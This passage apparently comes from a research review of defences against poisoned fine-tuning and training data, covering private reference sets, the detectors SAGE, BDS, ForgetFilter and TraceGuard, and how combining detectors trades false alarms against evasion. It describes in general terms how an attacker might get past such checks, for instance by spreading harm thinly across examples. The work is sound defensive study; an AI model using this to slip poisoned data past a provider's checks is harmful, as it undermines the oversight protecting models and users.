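A provider can make evasion harder by keeping its reference data private. *SAGE* (2026) cleans image datasets by comparing each image with a small set of images verified as clean or poisoned, usually chosen after the attack. In its threat model, an attacker may know what such images generally look like but can't target the specific ones in the set. *SAGE* makes no claim about an attacker who knows the set and leaves adaptive tests to future work.

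Something similar might work for fine-tuning. BDS performed well with only 100 safe examples, so a provider could keep a large private pool and draw a different sample for each job. It could also vary the checkpoints at which it records losses. Each sample would still need to cover the same kinds of harm, because ForgetFilter stopped distinguishing toxic text when the safe data were about something else. Keeping the pool private would also give limited protection, since any attacker can guess that it contains refusals of dangerous requests.

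A provider can also combine signals, but the rule for combining them affects both false alarms and how easily an attacker can evade detection. Suppose a provider has three independent detectors, each with a 5% false-positive rate. If the provider acts on any single flag, an attacker has to fool all three detectors, but the provider flags about 14% of benign examples. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but the attacker then has to fool only one.

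TraceGuard ranks examples in five ways, treats those near the top of several rankings as more suspicious, and chooses how much to remove without knowing how much of the data is poisoned. Across 19 attack setups, it removed an average of 98.4% of poisoned examples and 5.4% of clean ones. However, it failed in some tests where the attacker knew the whole method, and it removed good data from datasets that weren't poisoned. Its rankings also all use the same kind of information, the relationships between images and their text.

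A provider could combine checks that differ more from one another, such as a token-level score on each example, a measure of how far fine-tuning has moved the weights, and an audit of the finished model. An attacker who spread the harm thinly enough across examples to pass the first check would still have to get the total effect past the other two. None of these studies tested such a combination on a customer's text data, so it is unknown whether it would stop an attacker who knew about all three checks.
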